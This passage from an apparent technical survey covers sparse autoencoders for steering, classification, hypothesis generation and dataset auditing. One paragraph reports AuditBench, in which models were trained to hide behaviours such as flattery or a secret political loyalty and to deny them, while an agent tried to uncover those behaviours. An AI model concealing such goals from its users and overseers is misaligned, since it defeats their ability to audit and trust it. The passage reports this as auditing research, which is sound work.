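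The new labels were probably easier than the original concepts, because prompting also scored higher with them. To check whether better labels explained the result, the pair restored the original Neuronpedia labels of their chosen latents. Those latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones, so the method had found better latents as well as better labels. But choosing the best 50 pairs shows what a dictionary's most successful latents can do, and a particular concept that someone needs may not be among them. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

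Two other papers from 2026 look for better ways to select latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour aren't always the best for steering. Latents with directions close to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that splitting had spread the concept over several of them. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the directions of neighbouring latents to predict how strongly a latent must be pushed to have a given effect. The rank correlation was at most about 0.55 in absolute value, and the prediction worked less well in deep layers.

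### Steering the output language

Language labels are easy to get, and it is easy to check whether a model answers in the right language. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 questions in each of 32 languages and tried to make it answer in a chosen one. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance to the question. The difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. Prompting scored about 68 and a linear probe 48.6. This report counts the difference in means as supervised because it requires a language label for every text, although the paper calls it unsupervised.

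Both versions of the difference in means used 10 million tokens per language. The SAE version averaged the latents' strengths for the target and source languages, subtracted one average from the other, and used the decoder to turn the result into a change in the activation. Its direction is closely related to the raw one. An activation x is the sum of its reconstruction, W_dec f + b, and an error e. If Δ stands for the target-language average minus the source-language average, then

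Δx = W_dec Δf + Δe

The raw method steers along Δx and the SAE method along W_dec Δf, so the two directions differ only by Δe, the difference in the autoencoder's average error between the two languages. Poor selection of latents can't explain the gap in their results, because the SAE method uses every latent in proportion to how much it differs between the languages. Either the autoencoder left important information about language in its error, or the two methods differed in their settings.

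Autoencoders were available only for layers 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25. The selected layer was 20 for raw activations and 25 for the autoencoder, and because the settings differed, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the comparison can't isolate the autoencoder as the cause of the gap. But the difference in layers alone probably doesn't explain it. Layer 25 gave the best autoencoder result, so using layer 20 for both methods wouldn't have helped the autoencoder.

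Strength is harder to rule out. According to the paper's main text, the SAE method did best at strength 15, the highest value tested, so a higher strength might have worked better. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the selected strength as 5, which would make this less concerning.

The scores for individual languages are consistent with the autoencoder having lost information. The SAE method scored 85.4 for Chinese, compared with 97.6 for the raw method. The scores were 10.0 and 84.6 for Japanese, and 11.3 and 96.9 for Vietnamese. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's training text may have covered some languages poorly.

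### Dictionaries trained for one task

If a general dictionary lacks the right features, researchers can train one for the task. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* does this with ClassifSAE, which trains a TopK autoencoder on the activations of a language model already fine-tuned to classify the same texts. At the same time, it trains a small classifier to predict the model's answer from a subset of the latents, which encourages the autoencoder to put the information that matters for the task into that subset. Another loss term discourages latents from being active on more than about 10% of texts.

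The paper compared 20 concepts from ClassifSAE with 20 from an ordinary TopK autoencoder, for which a probe selected the useful latents after training. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that sorts news articles, removing a ClassifSAE concept changed the predicted category for an average of 33% of the texts that expressed it, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary autoencoder. Texts that activated the same ClassifSAE concept were also slightly more similar to each other, with a score of 0.131 against 0.118. However, the model kept its original prediction for 97.5% of texts when it used ClassifSAE's reconstruction, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary autoencoder's.

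Much of the causal effect in ClassifSAE follows from its design, because training concentrates the information for the decision in a few latents. The baselines were other concept-discovery methods, not supervised directions, so the result shows that task labels can improve a discovered dictionary, but not that the dictionary is better than an ordinary probe. ClassifSAE's concepts fall between curated and discovered, because the labels specify the news categories but not the 20 finer concepts the autoencoder learns.

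### Missing latents and badly chosen ones

When an autoencoder does badly on a task, the concept may be missing from its dictionary, in which case the researcher needs a new dictionary. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong latent, in which case a better search of the same dictionary is enough.

A search with labelled examples can help show why a chosen latent performs poorly. If the search finds another single latent that works, as it often did for detection in AxBench, the original latent was the wrong choice. If only a combination of latents works, the concept may be split across them. If a probe succeeds on the raw activation but fails even with all the latents, the missing information is probably in the reconstruction error. For steering, the search has to test each latent's effect on the output.

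Kantamneni and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations for why probes failed on altered texts. They suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant latents, so for each of three tasks they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the altered texts had lowered it.

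The latents themselves were a bigger problem. On a task of detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't reveal this. The dictionary might contain another latent for the French phrase, but English examples alone would give no reason to choose it.

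Their other results suggest that a larger dictionary wouldn't solve the problem. Widening the dictionary from about 16,000 to a million latents made little difference to the probes, while allowing more active latents per token improved them. Strict sparsity may therefore discard information useful for probing. Among eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

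Most published comparisons change the dictionary, the selection method and the baseline at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing every combination of several dictionaries and several selection rules, with the same labels and the same amount of tuning for the supervised alternatives. If the ranking changed mainly with the selection rule, researchers could get more from existing dictionaries, but better selection rules would be of limited use if it changed mainly with the dictionary.

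## What discovery finds that a prepared list misses

A probe, a difference in means or a plain prompt usually does at least as well as a sparse autoencoder when researchers name the concept in advance, as they do when detecting whether a text mentions dogs or steering a model toward a chosen concept. In *Position*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better suited to searches where the concept is the output, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know that it predicts clicks.

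Peng and colleagues explain why sparse autoencoders do poorly on known concepts. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from, so a probe on latents starts at a disadvantage. Prompting steers well because companies train chat models to follow instructions. But a sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains thousands of candidate concepts, and neither a probe nor a steering prompt produces such a list.

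Errors also do less harm in a search than in detection. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector of surprise, but a researcher can still get the idea of testing surprise from it. The researcher can then have a language model label every headline for surprise and test whether the labels predict clicks.

This check catches false discoveries but not missed ones. If absorption or an unlucky random seed leaves the dictionary without a usable latent for surprise, there is no candidate to test. Labelling text is also not enough to answer questions about the model itself. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in that word. The text did not yet mention a rabbit, so the team had to intervene on the features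 to confirm that the model was planning its rhyme.

The argument hardly depends on autoencoders. It would hold for any method that produces a long list of precise, nameable features, including one based on neurons if they are as interpretable as their defenders believe.

### From a dictionary to a tested hypothesis

The same five researchers had already built such a search, HypotheSAEs, which they describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). They first turn each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then train a TopK autoencoder with about a thousand latents on these embeddings. The dictionary can be small because it only has to describe one collection of texts. The result is a table Z with a row for each text and a column for each latent.

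Next, they select the latents that predict an outcome y, such as a restaurant's rating, by finding the weights β that minimise

(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

where N is the number of texts. The L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and they adjust λ until 20 latents remain. GPT-4o then reads ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the name that best predicts the latent's strength on 200 sampled texts.

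Finally, GPT-4o-mini labels new texts for each named concept, without using the latents. A regression on all 20 sets of labels shows which concepts still predict the outcome when the others are included. Because there are 20 tests, a concept counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

The last step is necessary because a name may predict the outcome less well than its latent. Let the *gap* be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a concept, or between texts on which a latent is active and inactive. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

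gap for the name ≥ gap for the latent − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is how often the latent is active when the concept is present or how often the concept is present when the latent is active, whichever is lower. Similarly, q is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is inactive, whichever is lower. If the latent's gap is 0.20, m is 0.9 and q is 0.95, then δ is about 0.11 and the name must have a gap of at least 0.09. If m falls to 0.8, δ rises to 0.21, which is more than the latent's gap, so the formula no longer guarantees that the name has any gap. The significant concepts for headlines had gaps of only 0.09 to 0.26, and for effects of this size the guarantee helps only if the names are very accurate.

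Researchers can change the selection step without changing the rest. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for variables the researcher already knows about. In restaurant reviews, for example, this could help find latents that predict the rating among restaurants with similar prices. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines large-scale testing with a dictionary trained on other text, so the candidates are fixed before anyone looks at the data. Such testing needs care because, if none of 65,536 latents had any real effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce more than 3,000 false findings.

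### Comparisons with topic models and language models

Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it directly for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 concepts per collection:

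| Method | Significant for headline clicks | Significant for review ratings | Significant for speaker's party | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The lead in prediction was smaller than the lead in the number of concepts. For headlines, Movva and colleagues' 20 concepts together had an AUC of 0.69, against 0.66 for NLParam's. For reviews, HypoGeniC's concepts explained slightly more of the variance in ratings than theirs did, 78% against 76%. Movva and colleagues say that some of HypoGeniC's concepts merely restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience. That is a fair criticism, but six of their own 15 significant concepts for reviews are overlapping complaints about staff or service. With 10,000 new reviews,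 even overlapping concepts can each be significant. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, so it might do considerably better with a current model.

HypotheSAEs found differences between Republican and Democratic speeches that earlier studies had missed. Economists had already listed 300 phrases that distinguish the two parties' speeches, and these phrases alone predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant concepts from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. The concepts were also easier to interpret. For example, "oil companies" is a Democratic phrase but doesn't show whether the speaker is praising or attacking the companies, while the corresponding concept was criticism of oil companies.

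Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an existing dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B. They ran each document through the model and recorded every latent's highest activation on any token. The documents can come from any source, because Llama only has to process them. To compare two collections, the researchers calculated the share of documents in each that activated a given latent, then subtracted one share from the other. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. On average, the differences they found were larger than those from two methods that used a language model to compare the texts, and those methods cost two to eight times as much.

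They also looked for concepts that unexpectedly occur together. Their measure compares how often two latents are active in the same document with how often chance would predict:

NPMI = ln[P(i and j) / (P(i)P(j))] / −ln P(i and j)

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that are active only together. If two latents are each active in 10 of 1,000 documents and share five of them, the value is about 0.74. The researchers kept only high-scoring pairs whose names differed in meaning, because pairs such as "dog" and "pet" are uninteresting.

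In one test, researchers planted ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones, with patterns such as baseball rules written in slang and Croatian text full of emojis. The autoencoder method recovered the patterns. A language model that read the whole collection found them only with some orderings of the documents.

### An unexpected habit in Tulu 3

Jiang and colleagues then applied the correlation method to 10,000 prompts and responses from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open chat model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts often occurred with a latent for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The model that generated the data had received a formatting instruction to include it.

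They then checked whether Tulu 3 had learned this behaviour. On new prompts, it often used the sentence when a problem had several parts and featured a character, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model, never did. Nobody had chosen this behaviour to look for, and the language-model baseline, which read the data in batches and listed correlations, did not find it. Counting repeated phrases might have found the sentence, but not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

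A larger test of auditing was less favourable to autoencoders. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then used various tools to try to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised success to 58.0%. A sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model.

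The two results may differ because the researchers fed the dictionary different data. In the Tulu study, they had thousands of examples that contained the behaviour. The AuditBench agent saw latents from 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. The tool also discarded tokens whose active latents had no common theme. This would remove noise, but could also remove useful features that lack an obvious theme.

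### Spelling, punctuation and grammar

Many concepts that a model needs would seem too trivial to put on a list. Atlas, the pipeline behind Steerling-8B's curated concepts, labels whole passages by subject, purpose and tone. "Contains a full stop" would be a useless label for a passage because almost every passage has one, but a model that predicts individual tokens has to determine where each sentence ends.

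About a dozen of the 50 discovered concepts that Guide Labs published concern punctuation, layout or encoding, and many more concern grammar. Few of the 50 are subjects that a library would use to classify books.

| Kind of concept | Name from Guide Labs | Some promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Em Dash Parentheticals | "—it", "—which", "—who" |
| Typographic errors | Mid-Sentence Run-On Capitals | ".Our", ".They", ",the" |
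| Grammatical function | Conditional Conjunctions | "if", "unless", "whether", "elif" |
| Word formation | Hyphenated Compound Modifiers | "-year", "-mile", "-fold" |
| Notation | Digit Characters | "3", "16", "29" |

A linguist listing English conjunctions wouldn't include the Python keyword "elif", though it belongs with "if" because both introduce a condition. The model also has separate concepts for digits and spelled-out numbers, which a subject list would probably combine. Its concept for missing spaces after punctuation could help someone clean up scraped text.

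The concepts' names are less certain than their token lists. Guide Labs calls one concept "Encoding Failures (Mojibake)", meaning text garbled by the wrong character encoding, because 12 of its 18 tokens display as the symbol for an unreadable character. But tokenizers often split emojis and rare characters into pieces that display the same way on their own. The list also seems to include an invisible character that follows many emojis, so the concept may be about emojis instead, but settling this would require the text that activates it.

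The 50 examples may not be typical, but Guide Labs' count for its prototype model PRISM covers the model's whole dictionary. More than half of the prototypes represent word forms and grammar, about 6% numbers and times, 3% boilerplate text, and 2% web addresses and identifiers.

Discovery can also group longer passages by function instead of topic. Dury (2026), in *From Topic to Transition Structure*, split 9,766 books from Project Gutenberg into 25 million short passages and trained a small network to give similar vectors to passages that occur near each other. The network was too small to memorise all 373 million training pairs, so it had to learn patterns that recur across books. K-means clusters of its vectors included confrontations, sailors' dialect and courtroom cross-examinations, whereas clusters of ordinary embeddings followed topics such as fear or money. The distinction isn't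 perfect, since one of the new clusters, military dispatches from the Franco-Prussian War, is as much a topic as a style. Still, the results show that the training signal affects which concepts a method can discover, and that the method doesn't have to be an autoencoder.

### Features for operations

Some features may represent an operation the model performs on whatever words are in the prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, distinguish *value-like* features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city is in, from *pointer-like* features, which support operations such as copying. In one of their tasks, which requires the same operation in every prompt but a different answer, Gemma 2 2B is given a random sequence of words, then the start of that sequence again, and has to supply the word that came next the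 first time.

For each feature, they measured how its removal changed the model's token scores in many contexts:

Δ = scores without the feature − scores with it

They used the autoencoder's reconstruction in both cases, so reconstruction error couldn't account for the difference. In all three autoencoder designs they tested, a feature's Δ vectors rarely all pointed in one direction, as they would if the feature always had the same effect. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

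A copying feature would score badly on coherence even if it worked perfectly. Suppose it adds 5 to the score of the word it should copy, and that word is different in each of 100 prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, each word's score rises by only 0.05, and the effects in any two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0. A list of the tokens the feature promotes on average would look random. However, scattered effects don't prove that a feature copies anything, because a feature with no clear role could also produce them.

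Steerling-8B's concept module can't contain a copying feature of this kind. Each concept adds the same direction to the final activation whenever it is active, so it can't promote one word in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next. The transformer layers have to do the copying before the concept module receives the result. Neither the module's curated concepts nor its discovered ones therefore include operations.

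Someone compiling concepts by tagging passages would also have no reason to list a feature recognisable only by its effects, such as the reputation latent in Gemma 2 9B.

Concepts for typographic errors could score low for the same reason as the tab-indented code tokens, since ".Our" and ",the" are both missing a space but are unrelated in meaning. In Tulu 3, the useful discovery was a link between several latents, so the coherence of any single latent's promoted tokens would have been a poor measure of that link's value.

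### How to measure coverage

Nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts, so researchers can measure coverage only indirectly. One way is to see how many concepts from an existing list a method recovers. Movva and colleagues marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then checked how closely the discovered concepts matched those topics. The average F1 score was 0.58 for HypotheSAEs, 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for both NLParam and HypoGeniC. On congressional bills, HypotheSAEs and BERTopic scored almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.65, and a language model judged BERTopic's names to be closer to the true topics. These tests don't count real concepts that are missing from the list, which are the main thing discovery is supposed to find.

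Another way to find gaps in a list of concepts is to measure what the concepts leave unexplained. If a full embedding predicts clicks much better than all the named concepts together, some concepts are missing or badly named. Removing Steerling-8B's residual is a similar test for a language model. But a missing concept that matters in only a few texts can have little effect on average performance.

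Repeated training runs offer a rough estimate of how many features a single run misses. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them, or about 13,400. The ecologists' formula would give a total of

32,000 × 32,000 / 13,400 ≈ 76,000

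The formula assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. The true total is higher than the estimate if some features are found in almost every run and others hardly ever, and lower if many unshared latents are by-products of training or different ways of dividing the same subspace. The estimate also excludes features that this kind of autoencoder can't learn in any run.

Rare concepts are the hardest to cover because general text contains few examples for a dictionary to learn from. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work that improved access to rare concepts by sampling more specialised text and weighting examples differently in the training loss. To choose that text, researchers need some idea of what they are looking for. Once they can name a rare concept, they can write examples of it and train a probe, even if no autoencoder has learned it.
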